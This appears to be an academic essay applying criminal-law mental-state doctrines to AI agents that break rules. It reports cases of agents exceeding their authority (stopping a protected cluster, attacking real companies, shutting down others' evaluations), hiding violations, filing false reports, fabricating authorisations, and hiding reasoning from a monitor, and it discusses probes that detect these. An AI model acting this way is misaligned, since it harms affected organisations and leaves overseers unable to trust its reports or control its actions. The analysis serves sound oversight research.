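The organisation counts as knowing the fact if its best available score for that fact passes a threshold that depends on the stakes. Suppose the agents share a searchable list of legal holds. A search takes 2 seconds and is wrong 5% of the time, and the reference time is 60 seconds. The score is 0.95 ÷ (1 + 2/60), or about 0.92. If the fact is instead buried in the cataloguer's private notes and takes ten minutes to retrieve with the same error rate, the score is about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.8, the organisation knew about archive 14 only in the first case.

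Perrier's measure is a better guide to how the company should arrange its agents than a simple sum of everything they know. But it is a broad definition of knowledge, because it counts facts that nobody looked up. The Code defines knowledge using the word "aware". A fact that an agent could have found in two seconds is one it *should* have been aware of, and the Code uses that wording for negligence. Perrier maps the measure onto several legal standards, including constructive knowledge, which covers what a company ought to have known. The measure fits that standard better than it fits actual knowledge.

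The same choice arises inside a single model. If part of its internal activity encodes a prohibition but the decision never draws on it, the model would still count as knowing about the prohibition under a collective knowledge rule. The critics' objection applies here too, because nothing that selected the action had access to the prohibition. Investigators who want "knowledge" to mean that the agent could have held back because of what it knew should not add together what separate parts know in either case.

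Some group violations can be classified without adding together what different agents knew. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Many of the agents whose transcripts they checked recognised that the attack was out of scope. An agent that recognised this and joined anyway had the relevant knowledge by itself, whatever the others knew. The checks covered too few transcripts to show that all 700 recognised this, and attributing the recognition to the whole group would conceal which agents joined despite recognising that the attack was out of scope and which never considered the question.

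## Whether a system knew it was breaking a rule and meant to

An agent that recognises an attack as out of scope and joins it anyway knows it is breaking a rule. Prosecutors usually don't have to prove that a human defendant knew he was committing a crime, only that he knew what he was doing. A man who takes a horse he knows belongs to his neighbour cannot defend himself by saying he had never heard of a law against theft.

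Strategic circumvention, by contrast, requires the agent to know about the restriction, so proof that it changed the test folder on purpose is not enough.

### Ignorance of the rule and mistakes about permission

Under section 2.02(9) of the Code, prosecutors need not prove that the defendant knew his conduct was an offence, or was reckless or negligent about whether it was, unless the offence or another part of the Code requires it. England's *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law* traces this principle to Roman civil law. An English court applied it harshly in 1231, imprisoning a man for entering land he wrongly believed he owned, although he had acted on a lawyer's advice. The traditional justification is that the law is definite and anyone can learn it. Roman law made exceptions for people who had little chance to learn the rules peculiar to the city of Rome, such as soldiers away on duty.

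The Code confines the principle to the law that defines the offence. Under section 2.04(1)(a), a mistake about any other law, like a mistake of fact, is a defence if it means the defendant lacked a mental state the offence requires. England uses an example from the legal scholar Joshua Dressler in which a woman takes her car back from a mechanic she thinks is overcharging her. State law may entitle the mechanic to keep the car until she pays. She presumably knows theft is a crime, but if she doesn't know about the mechanic's right, she may have a defence.

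Criminal trespass is a closer parallel to an AI agent exceeding its authority. Under the Code, a trespasser must know that he is not "licensed or privileged" to be there. A licence is roughly permission, and a privilege is a legal right to enter without it. Someone who honestly believes he has either is not guilty, however foolish the belief, because the lack of permission is an element of the offence and he doesn't know about it.

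A user's instruction to an agent could work either way. If "do not change the test folder" is like the law of theft, it is enough that the agent purposely changed a file it knew was in the folder, even if it didn't know about the instruction. If the instruction is like a landowner's refusal of entry, the agent must also know that it lacks permission.

The comparison with trespass fits better, since an agent on someone else's computer has only the authority that person gives it. The justification for the stricter rule also applies poorly to agents, because a citizen can look up the law, while an agent usually learns a user's wishes only from the text its scaffold supplies. If the scaffold shortens a long conversation and drops an instruction, the agent may have no way to recover it. Section 2.04(3) provides a narrow excuse for people in a similar position, when the authorities have not published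 a law or otherwise made it reasonably available. It also excuses people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong. An agent would have a comparable excuse if its developer's written guidance mistakenly allowed it to edit tests.

England finds that judges in states with Code-based statutes often impose strict liability because they treat a mistake about an element of an offence as a mistake about whether the conduct is criminal. A safety team could make a similar error by assuming that, because the team knew an agent lacked permission, the agent knew it too.

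### Offences that require knowledge of the law

A few offences do require the defendant to know about the legal duty he is breaking. A leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cheek v. United States* (1991). John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending seminars run by a group that considered the federal tax system unconstitutional. He testified that he sincerely believed he was acting lawfully. The trial judge told the jurors that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defence, and they convicted him.

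The U.S. Supreme Court set the convictions aside. The tax offences required wilfulness, which the Court defined as the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". If Cheek truly believed, however unreasonably, that the tax code did not treat wages as income, he did not know of the duty. The Court explained that Congress had made this exception because tax law is so complex that people can break it by innocent mistake.

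Cheek also argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional, and the Court held that this belief was no defence. Someone who concludes that a law is invalid has understood what it requires. This distinction is useful for agents too. The Django agent may have thought that its constraint protected only existing test files, which would be like believing that wages are not income. An agent that writes "this restriction makes no sense here" and edits the files must have known about the rule and rejected it.

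A claimed misunderstanding can also be false. In civil cases Cheek brought or joined, courts had already told him that many of his arguments were frivolous, and jurors could use such evidence when deciding whether to believe him. An investigator can likewise check whether the agent received a correction earlier in the run.

*Ratzlaf v. United States* is closer still to strategic circumvention. It concerned "structuring", which means splitting a cash transaction into parts too small for a bank to have to report. The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) held that to convict a person of structuring, the government had to prove not only that he meant to avoid the report but also that he knew structuring was unlawful. Ginsburg (1994), writing for the majority, reasoned that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". The contentious decision reversed the rule that most federal appeals courts had followed,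 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*.

The case shows that a person can plan a way round one rule without knowing that another rule forbids doing so. Suppose an agent finds that its network connection to a website is blocked and reaches the site through a different server. It has treated the block as an obstacle and planned a way round it. But it may have taken the block for a technical fault, which engineers work round every day, or for a security measure that it had no authority to bypass. The plan is the same in both cases, but the agent knows it is doing something forbidden only in the second. A workaround in a transcript is therefore good evidence that the agent planned its actions, but weaker evidence that it knowingly broke a rule.

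### Four questions about one violation

Asking whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule and meant to do so combines four questions:

1. Did the agent's internal activity encode the rule when it acted?
2. Did the agent treat the rule as applying to this particular action?
3. Did the rule affect what the agent chose to do?
4. Was getting round the rule a means to the agent's goal, or a side effect that it foresaw?

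The answers can differ between agents that all purposely change the contents of the test folder.

| What the agent does | Encoded? | Applied? | Affected the choice? | Role of getting round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a test after losing track of the instruction | No | No | No | None |
| Adds a new test, taking the instruction to cover only existing files | Yes | No | Perhaps, by steering it away from an edit | None |
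| Recognises that an edit is forbidden and makes it openly | Yes | Yes | Not enough to prevent the edit | Foreseen side effect |
| Recognises that an edit is forbidden and hides it inside a script | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the method | Means |

Only the agents in the last two rows break the rule knowingly, and only the one that wrote the script engages in strategic circumvention. An investigator could tell these two apart by removing the rule and rerunning the task. The agent that edited openly would probably make the same edit, but the other would have no reason to write the script. Ashton and others use the same kind of test to define intention, but apply it to the outcome instead of the rule.

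### Tasks that differ in one fact

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) introduces CAPE-Bench, a set of tests that comes close to isolating the effect of a rule. It has 24 task templates in which an agent manages simulated computer systems, for example by exporting data, granting access or cutting cloud costs. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or a message from the owner. That fact determines whether the agent has authority to take a critical action. Both versions use the same tools and random seed, so the researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to that fact.

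They tested four open-weight models, whose internal activity outsiders can examine. They called a violation "informed" if the agent had read the decisive fact before acting. After reading it, Gemma-4 committed a violation in 13% of episodes, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%.

Calling a violation "informed" means that the relevant fact was in the text the agent received, much as a court might find that someone received a letter. The agent may not have applied that fact to what it was doing, so an informed violation is not necessarily a knowing one.

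In one episode, the user asks a Muse agent to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month. The standing policy requires approval for high-impact actions. The agent finds that stopping one cluster of machines would save enough money. It looks up the cluster and learns that another team has reserved it for a customer demonstration and that stopping it is not allowed. In its reasoning, the agent mentions that it needs permission, then examines the stop command. It then runs the command, which stops the cluster.

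The agent begins its next reasoning with "It stopped!" and wonders how the command could have worked when stopping was not allowed. It later runs the same command again. Only after that does it write that it has violated policy by stopping the cluster without permission, and it asks for permission as though it had not yet acted. After a refusal, it presents the stop in its final report as something it did not do.

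The agent had certainly applied the rule to the action before it first ran the command, so this looks like a clear case of a knowing violation. But the agent seemed surprised, so it may have expected the system to refuse. If so, the first stop was closer to recklessness, because the agent took a risk that the command would work. The second attempt can't be explained this way, although the cluster had already stopped by then. Neither attempt was strategic circumvention, because the agent used the forbidden command directly instead of looking for a way around the restriction.

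### A probe of the moment before the action

Fayyazi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict violations from the models' internal activity. The probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in a summary of that activity by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. They read the activity after the agent finished reasoning for a turn and before it wrote the command.

The probe had to distinguish violations from two kinds of harmless action: the agents' other actions in the same tasks, and the same critical action in the version of the task that authorised it. Without the authorised actions, a probe could succeed by recognising dangerous commands, whether or not the agent had permission.

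They report the probe's accuracy as an AUROC, which stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless action:

AUROC = Pr(score of a violation > score of a harmless action)

Suppose three violations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless actions score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a violation with a harmless action, and the violation scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Fayyazi and colleagues compare only actions by the same model on the same task template, because otherwise the probe could score well just by recognising tasks in which violations were common. They then average the results across these groups, giving larger groups more weight.

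The probe's AUROC just before the action was high, at 0.941, but methods that used only text did about as well. A classifier based on the words the agent had read and written reached 0.934, and a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning reached 0.944 on the part of the data where the researchers tested it. When the comparison included only the authorised version of the same action, the probe's score fell to 0.916, slightly below both text methods. For this purpose, the internal activity contained little that a careful reader could not have learned from the transcript.

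Earlier in the episode, the probe was much less accurate and only slightly better than the other two methods. Right after the agent read the decisive fact, the probe predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.580, against 0.546 for the word classifier and 0.551 for the language model. This suggests that learning about the restriction did not settle what the agent would do, which fits Okcu and colleagues' finding that a model's choice often changes during its reasoning.

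Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise more false alarms than correct ones. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 critical actions, of which 20 are unauthorised, and the probe flags 90% of the unauthorised actions and 10% of the authorised ones. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. An investigator who treated each alarm as proof of a knowing violation would be wrong about five times out of six.

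### Belief or correlation

Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that their probe detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, partly because it also works on kinds of task missing from its training, with an AUROC of 0.81. This makes it less likely that the probe had merely memorised features of particular tasks.

Their other main reason comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. Agents accepted planted instructions signed with the user's name as real requests, and the probe did not flag the resulting actions. That would happen if the probe detected belief and the agents thought they had permission, but it might also have happened because the probe worked badly on unfamiliar tasks.

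Another result counts against Fayyazi and colleagues' interpretation. After they recalibrated the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it distinguished agents following planted instructions from agents doing ordinary work, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98. Yet they say the agents following planted instructions believed they had permission. A probe of this design can therefore be trained to flag actions that the agent thinks are allowed. The property it detects depends on its training examples, so its design does not guarantee that it detects belief.

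The training examples in CAPE-Bench don't distinguish what the agent believes from what is true. They use the environment's record of whether the agent had authority, and an agent that has read the decisive fact will usually hold a belief that matches the record. A probe trained on these examples could therefore learn to detect that the text contains a prohibition and that the agent is about to take a critical action, even if the agent has never connected the two.

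A better test would use runs in which the agent misreads the fact. Suppose two clusters have similar names, and the agent stops one that it is allowed to stop but mistakenly thinks is covered by the prohibition. The probe is tracking the agent's belief if it flags the action, and something closer to the real situation if it doesn't.

Fayyazi and colleagues cite work by Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) showing that probes applied before a model acts can detect its situation rather than the action it is about to take. They also say that separating knowing lies from ignorance is an unsolved problem for deception detectors. A September 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire is titled "Models know when they're reward hacking", but Fayyazi and colleagues group it with studies that predict a model's next action. Predicting that a model will exploit a loophole is easier than establishing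 that it knows the exploit is forbidden.

Even a probe that detected beliefs perfectly would leave the third and fourth questions unanswered. The paired tasks can help with the third. If an agent stops the cluster in 95 out of 100 authorised runs but only 13 out of 100 unauthorised ones, the restriction evidently changes its choice in most runs. The investigator still has to find out whether the agent overlooked the restriction or overrode it in those 13 runs. If the agent also used a different method in them, such as an indirect command that it never uses when it has permission, circumvention becomes a more likely explanation.

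### Written reasoning and false reports

An agent's written reasoning is the most obvious evidence of what it knew, but it can leave out the relevant knowledge. Fayyazi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and co-authors, which found that reasoning models omit factors that drive their answers. To give some agents a reason to leave things out, Fayyazi's team told them that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions and instructed them to write only about concrete technical steps. Just before each agent's final report, the team tried to predict whether it would misrepresent what the agent had done.

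For the agents under this pressure, the probe had an AUROC of 0.809 and the language model that read their reasoning had 0.652. The language model did no better without the pressure, scoring 0.654, so the pressure does not explain its low score. The word classifier scored 0.777 under pressure, and its difference from the probe was within the margin of error. Internal activity can therefore still be informative when an agent censors its reasoning, but simple patterns in the rest of the transcript were nearly as informative.

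False reports are also evidence of whether a system knowingly broke a rule. After an informed violation, 71% of Muse's reports and 46% of Qwen3.8's were false, compared with 7% for gpt-oss and 5% for Gemma-4. Muse and Qwen3.8 broke the rules least often but were the least honest about it, so counting only violations would mislead a team about which models to trust. Forgetting does not explain most of the false reports that followed a late request for permission. When the researchers gave the agent an accurate log of its actions before it wrote its report, the rate of these false reports fell only from 80% to 71%.

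Across 1,081 informed violations, the report was false 70% of the time if the agent had asked for permission after acting and 8% of the time if it had not. This gap is partly due to differences between the models. Muse often asked late, and about 70% of its reports were false whether or not it had done so. When Fayyazi and colleagues compared episodes within the same model and task template, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request, compared with almost nine times as likely in the raw figures.

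Courts let jurors treat a defendant's lies after a crime as evidence of a guilty mind, but caution them that innocent people sometimes lie too. The inference is riskier for an AI agent because a false report may show only what the agent had realised by the time it wrote it. The Muse agent described the stop as a policy violation only after running the command twice. The Code requires the mental state to prompt the act, so a later realisation cannot turn an earlier mistake into a knowing violation.

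False statements made before the act avoid that problem. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 changes that older commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, made to customer records in a customer service test. For 26% of the 227 changes that broke policy, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permissible, such as that the customer had booked within the past 24 hours. It did this for none of the 667 permitted changes.

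Fayyazi and colleagues interpret these statements as fabricated authorisations. The statements show that the agent had applied the policy, since they mention the condition that would have allowed the change. But an agent that had misread the booking date would say the same thing and then make the same forbidden change. A permitted change would rarely involve such a statement, because the agent could give the real reason. The contrast between 26% and zero is therefore compatible with honest mistakes as well as lies. An investigator could copy the run just before the statement and ask the agent in that copy for the booking date. A correct answer would suggest that the agent had the information and misrepresented it.

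### Concealment by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Hiding a violation while committing it is stronger evidence of knowledge than a false report afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, one involving a workaround for a restriction on its permissions and the other involving access to the correct answer to a task. Anthropic attributes the most problematic actions to early internal versions of the model and describes misaligned actions as rare.

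Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, and found that features associated with concealment were active when these early versions hid violations. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have linked to a concept, usually by checking which texts activate it. The hiding and the active features together are better evidence than either alone, because an agent might leave an edit out of the change history by accident, but an accident would not normally activate features for concealment.

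The evidence has limits similar to those of the CAPE-Bench probe. A feature linked to concealment might also become active when a model reads about concealment or considers whether someone else is hiding something. It would help to compare runs in which the model hid the edit with others, such as runs in which it had permission to make the same edit, or made it without permission and reported it openly. If the feature were active only when the model hid the edit, that would be evidence that it reflected what the model was trying to do.

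Concealment can also have different roles in a plan. An agent might hide an edit as a means to its goal, because a reviewer would otherwise reverse it. Or it might make the edit to complete the task, then notice the rule and alter the record to hide what it did. Both agents conceal something on purpose, but the first knew about the rule when it made the edit, and the second may not have. The order of events in the log can help distinguish the two cases, as can a rerun in which no reviewer will see the history.

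### When an agent may think it has permission

In all these cases, the researchers had decided in advance which actions were forbidden. Where the rule is only implied, people can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it broke a rule. In a 2025 experiment, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer's command line and asked them to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Some models changed the file that stored the position instead of trying to win on the board. Palisade and much of the press described this as cheating.

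Critics replied that editing a game file is cheating only in some circumstances. A programmer testing Stockfish might edit the file to see how the program handles a lost position, and a student might do it to practise an endgame. The models had broad access to the computer and were told to look around and to win against an opponent they probably couldn't beat. According to the critics, a model could reasonably conclude that its task was a puzzle about defeating a chess program and that the normal rules of chess did not apply.

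Defenders of the experiment answered that the models know the well-known rules of chess. They also pointed out that most of the models did not edit the file, which is hard to explain if the setup clearly invited it. They thought the models probably understood the user's wishes about equally well but differed in how much they cared about them.

Both sides accept that the models encoded the rules of chess, so they disagree mainly about the second question, whether the models treated those rules as applying to the task. Knowledge of the rules can't settle this, because someone who took the task to be a puzzle about a chess program would know them too. The behaviour of the other models is more relevant, but they may have been more cautious or less able to find the file. A direct test would be to instruct the models to win only by legal moves. Models that had misunderstood the task should then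 stop editing the file, and a belief that the edit was allowed could no longer explain the behaviour of any that continued. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction would probably reduce the exploits without ending them.

The behaviour counts as specification gaming whichever side is right, as the racing boat's did. But a model that believed it had permission did not knowingly break a rule, and its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if the rule were clear.

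A similar dispute concerns a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. A language model acting as a stock trader receives a tip about an upcoming merger, a warning about insider trading, and messages stressing how much the firm is counting on the model. In a published example, the model writes in its reasoning that the risk of not acting seems greater than the risk from insider trading, buys the shares, and later hides the reason for the trade.

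One critic argues that the model was following its employer's wishes. Managers who want something illegal done often hint at it so that they can deny it later, and the model might have taken the pressure as such a hint. On this reading, the firm wanted even the cover-up. The critic also cites the experiment's finding that system prompts strongly discouraging the behaviour reduced it to nearly zero, while prompts strongly encouraging it raised it to nearly 100%.

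That result fits the critic's explanation, since a strong prohibition might correct a mistaken belief about what the firm wants. But it might instead deter a model that knew from the start that it lacked permission. To tell these apart, an experimenter could have the manager say privately and credibly that the firm does not want illegal trades, without threat or emphasis. A model that had thought the firm was hinting at permission should then stop. If it kept making illegal trades and hid the reason from that manager too, tacit permission would be a poor explanation.

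Even if the critic is right about the hint, the hint changes the label for only one of the two rules. A model that thinks its employer wants the trade does not knowingly disobey its employer. But the employer cannot waive the ban on insider trading, and the model's reasoning shows that it had recognised the legal risk.

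## Mistaken beliefs and ignored risks

The trading model wrote about the legal risk before it bought the shares. If it had overlooked that risk, it could have been negligent but not reckless.

The *Model Penal Code* defines both recklessness and negligence in light of "the circumstances known to him", which matters when someone has given the actor false information. A motorist who drives the wrong way down a street because vandals have turned the sign round is not negligent just because he was mistaken. An investigator who suspects an AI agent of negligence must likewise start from the information in its prompt, even if that information was false.

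New Jersey adopted the Code's definition of negligence, and the *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) add that the word does not refer to the standard courts apply in civil cases. The Code requires a gross lapse, so an agent could take less care than a civil court expects without being negligent under the Code. This is true whether the court compares the agent with a careful person or with a similar machine.

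### Mistakes of fact

Under section 2.04, how far a mistake of fact helps as a defence depends on what the person noticed. Suppose a props master tells a stuntman that a gun holds blanks. The stuntman fires it at a colleague, but it holds a live round and the colleague dies. The stuntman pulled the trigger on purpose but didn't know he was firing a bullet. If nothing suggested that the props master was wrong, the stuntman has no culpable mental state about the bullet. If the live round was in plain view and he never looked, he may be negligent. If he saw it, thought it might be live and fired anyway, he is reckless.

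A person who makes an unreasonable mistake therefore lacks knowledge but may still be negligent. The Code also defines a reasonable belief as one that the actor is neither reckless nor negligent in holding, so a person can be reckless in holding a belief as well as in acting. This definition helps classify violations by AI agents that notice evidence against a convenient conclusion but adopt the conclusion anyway.

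Section 2.04(2) limits the defence of mistake. Suppose an agent has been told to leave a colleague's scratch folder alone. It deletes a folder it believes is that one, but the folder holds the company's customer records. The agent would have broken a rule even if it had been right, so its mistake doesn't excuse the violation but reduces it to the less serious one of deleting the scratch folder. An agent that attacks a real company, believing it to be the simulated one its task requires it to attack, has a better defence because it would have broken no rule if it had been right.

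### Wilful blindness

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can later deny knowing it. The Code's rule on this wilful blindness, section 2.02(7), makes an exception for someone who actually believes that the fact does not exist.

A leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one in Hong Kong, where the fryers carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could lawfully sell its version, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer didn't find the patent. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe it. To win, SEB had to show that Pentalpha had known about the infringement.

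The appeal court had considered it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test and set two requirements that go beyond recklessness. The defendant must believe that the fact is highly likely to exist and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both, since the Court could think of no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to plead ignorance later. Although this was a civil case, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the standard could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

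Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge. He pointed out that someone can believe a product has a high probability of infringing a patent and still conclude that it does not. The Code's exception protects that person, but the Court's two requirements do not include it. The difference matters for language models because they can write down a suspicion, then write reasons to dismiss it, and then act.

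A coding agent would be acting much as Pentalpha did if it suspected that a formatting tool would rewrite the test folder, and asked a reviewing model for permission to "tidy the project" without mentioning the folder. An agent that merely fails to read the tool's documentation is reckless at most, because it has taken no deliberate step to avoid the truth. An investigator could look for selective ignorance. If the agent reads the documentation in 90 of 100 runs when no rule is at stake, but in only 30 of 100 after it has written that the tool might touch a protected folder, it is probably choosing not to find out.

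### Three incidents in six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes real cases of mistaken belief. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model accounted for one run each.

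The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. But the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the evaluations.

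Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure does not measure how often the models attack real systems they come across, because many of the other runs may never have reached a real system.

In all six runs, the model broke into a system on purpose because that was its task. But its state of mind can vary about two facts: the system was real, and the owner had not agreed to the attack. The table assumes a rule, not stated in the prompts, against breaking into real organisations' systems without their consent. Its labels rely on Anthropic's reports of what the models believed. Those reports are based largely on the models' written reasoning, which can be an incomplete guide to their beliefs.

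| Stage | Best label | Rival label | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 takes a real company for its simulated target | Blameless mistake | Negligence | Whether a careful agent with the same prompt would have noticed |
| Opus 4.7 recognises that the company is real, reasons that it must be part of the exercise, and continues | Recklessness about consent | Negligence about consent | Whether it still doubted that the company had agreed |
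| Opus 4.7 recognises that the company is real and continues without such reasoning | Knowledge | Recklessness about consent | Whether it would have stopped if told that the company had not agreed |
| Mythos 5 decides that the internet is simulated and publishes malicious software | Negligence | Recklessness | How likely it thought it was, at that moment, that the internet was real |
| Mythos 5 explains away the real systems that run the software | Negligence | Knowledge, through wilful blindness | Whether it avoided a check in order to keep its belief |
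| The research model attacks a real company that it takes to be simulated | Negligence | Blameless mistake | Whether a careful agent would have questioned the number of targets |
| The research model concludes that the target is real and stops | No further violation | No further violation, but only because the target was useless | Whether it would have stopped if the target had seemed to hold the flag |

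### Continuing after recognising a real company

In the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it. This mistake was probably blameless at first, because a model that believes it has no internet access has good reason to think that a company with the right name is the right target. Anthropic adds that these exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that something is wrong.

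In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this recognition never led it to stop. Anthropic describes the model at one point as having learned that the environment was "likely" real. This doesn't rule out knowledge, because section 2.02(7) requires only awareness of a high probability.

In two of the runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it did not know that the company had not consented, like a trespasser who thinks he has permission. But the belief had little support. The model had just discovered that the prompt was wrong about the internet, so the prompt was poor evidence that a real business had agreed to be attacked. The model had also considered whether the company was part of the exercise, which raised the possibility that it wasn't. I think recklessness fits slightly better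 than negligence, unless the model had no doubt left.

The other two runs are harder to label because Anthropic's account is not entirely consistent. Anthropic first attributes this reasoning to two runs, but later says that whenever a model recognised a real system and kept going, it had assumed the system was part of the challenge. If the later explanation is right, all four runs probably deserve the same label, but if only two involved that assumption, the others look like knowing violations.

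The transcripts might show whether the model believed the company had consented. Anthropic has withheld them to protect the affected organisations, but was discussing an outside review in which METR would have access to all of them. An investigator with access to the model could also restart each run at the moment of recognition and add a line saying that the company had not agreed to take part. If the model stopped, it had probably been mistaken about consent. If it carried on, a belief in consent would no longer explain its behaviour.

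### Reasoning back into the simulation

Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software on a public registry that programmers use. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the organisations that certified the security of its connections and the computers showed the year as 2026.

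These were weak reasons. The certifying organisations were genuine, and a model should expect to be in use after the period its training data covers. The software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then accessed more of that company's infrastructure.

If its reasoning is an accurate guide, the model believed by the time it acted that the registry was simulated. It therefore did not know that it was attacking real systems, and if it had no doubt left, it was not reckless either. It could still have been negligent. Anthropic thinks the lengths the model went to would probably have shown a human participant that this was no longer just an evaluation. But the prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, and Anthropic calls the models' belief in a simulation "arguably" reasonable, so it is not certain that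 the model's mistake was a gross deviation from reasonable care.

A jury might instead find recklessness. Suppose a man remarks that shooting at a figure in a window would be murder if it were a person, then decides on thin evidence that it is a dummy and fires. He would have trouble persuading jurors that he had no doubt. For Mythos 5, an investigator could copy the run just before publication and ask the copies how likely the registry was to be real. If they put the chance at 30%, the model was probably aware of a substantial risk.

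An investigator could also test whether the belief depended on the model's goal by giving the model a harmless task on the same computer, such as installing an update, and asking whether the internet connection was real. If the model usually said yes, but called the connection simulated when an attack depended on it, it was probably believing what suited the task. It could then have been reckless in holding the belief, even sincerely.

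Wilful blindness is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that the model never revisited its conclusion. When automated scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted participants in the exercise. But Global-Tech also requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, and failing to reconsider is not one. The model also resembles the person in Kennedy's dissent, who suspects something and then concludes the opposite. If it sincerely believed that the registry was simulated, section 2.02(7) would not treat it as knowing that the registry was real.

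Anthropic judges that the model's conduct fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, and plans more training in this area. A developer can reasonably do this without deciding whether the model was negligent or reckless, but the answer could affect the training. A model that is bad at recognising real systems needs to learn what they look like, whereas one that discounts evidence while trying to finish a task needs to learn to stop and check when a mistake would cause serious harm.

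### Stopping once the target seemed real

The research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, assuming that everything it found was simulated. Negligence is easier to argue here than in the early part of the Opus 4.7 runs, because a careful agent might have wondered why an exercise contained so many machines. But if such exercises are often that large, the mistake may have been blameless.

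The model later noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to. The attack ended when the model stopped believing it was in a simulation, so that belief was probably one of the reasons it had thought the attack acceptable.

A less flattering possibility is that the research model stopped because a cloud account with no connection to the exercise was unlikely to contain the flag. Opus 4.7 faced a harder choice, since the real company had the same name as its target and could still have seemed the right place to look. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant the flag in a safe imitation of a real company and see whether the research model still stopped.

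### Failures of setup and failures of the model

Anthropic cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. The three models were given different exercises and saw different evidence that their targets were real. The newest model behaved best, which would fit a trend towards better judgement in more advanced models, but Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident of that trend. A proper comparison would run each model many times on the same exercise, with the same evidence appearing at the same point.

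Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, though it acknowledges that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. It found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. It lists precautions that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs in real time.

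Poor setup is a convincing explanation for the early stages, where a false statement in the prompt led the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7's later actions, because the model continued as before after discovering that the systems were real. But the prompt never specified which systems the model could attack. If the model thought the company had consented, a clear list of permitted targets might have stopped it, in which case poor setup would explain the later stages fairly well too.

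### "Reckless" in Anthropic's system cards

Developers also use the word "reckless" without reference to the Code. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applies it to models that appear to ignore explicit or common-sense safety-related constraints. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses the term "somewhat loosely" and does not generally mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning or risk assessment.

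Recklessness under the Code requires awareness of the risk, but the system card's definition does not. An agent that never noticed a constraint is "reckless" by that definition if its conduct appears to ignore the constraint, though under the Code it would be negligent at most. The definition also covers deliberate violations, which would be more culpable than reckless ones under the Code.

In one of the card's examples, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end an evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model used a method that also shut down all similar evaluations that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. The card's description is compatible with three of the Code's mental states. The model was reckless if it considered the warnings and took the risk, and probably negligent if the warnings played no part in its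 decision. It acted knowingly if it was practically certain that its method would stop everyone's evaluations.

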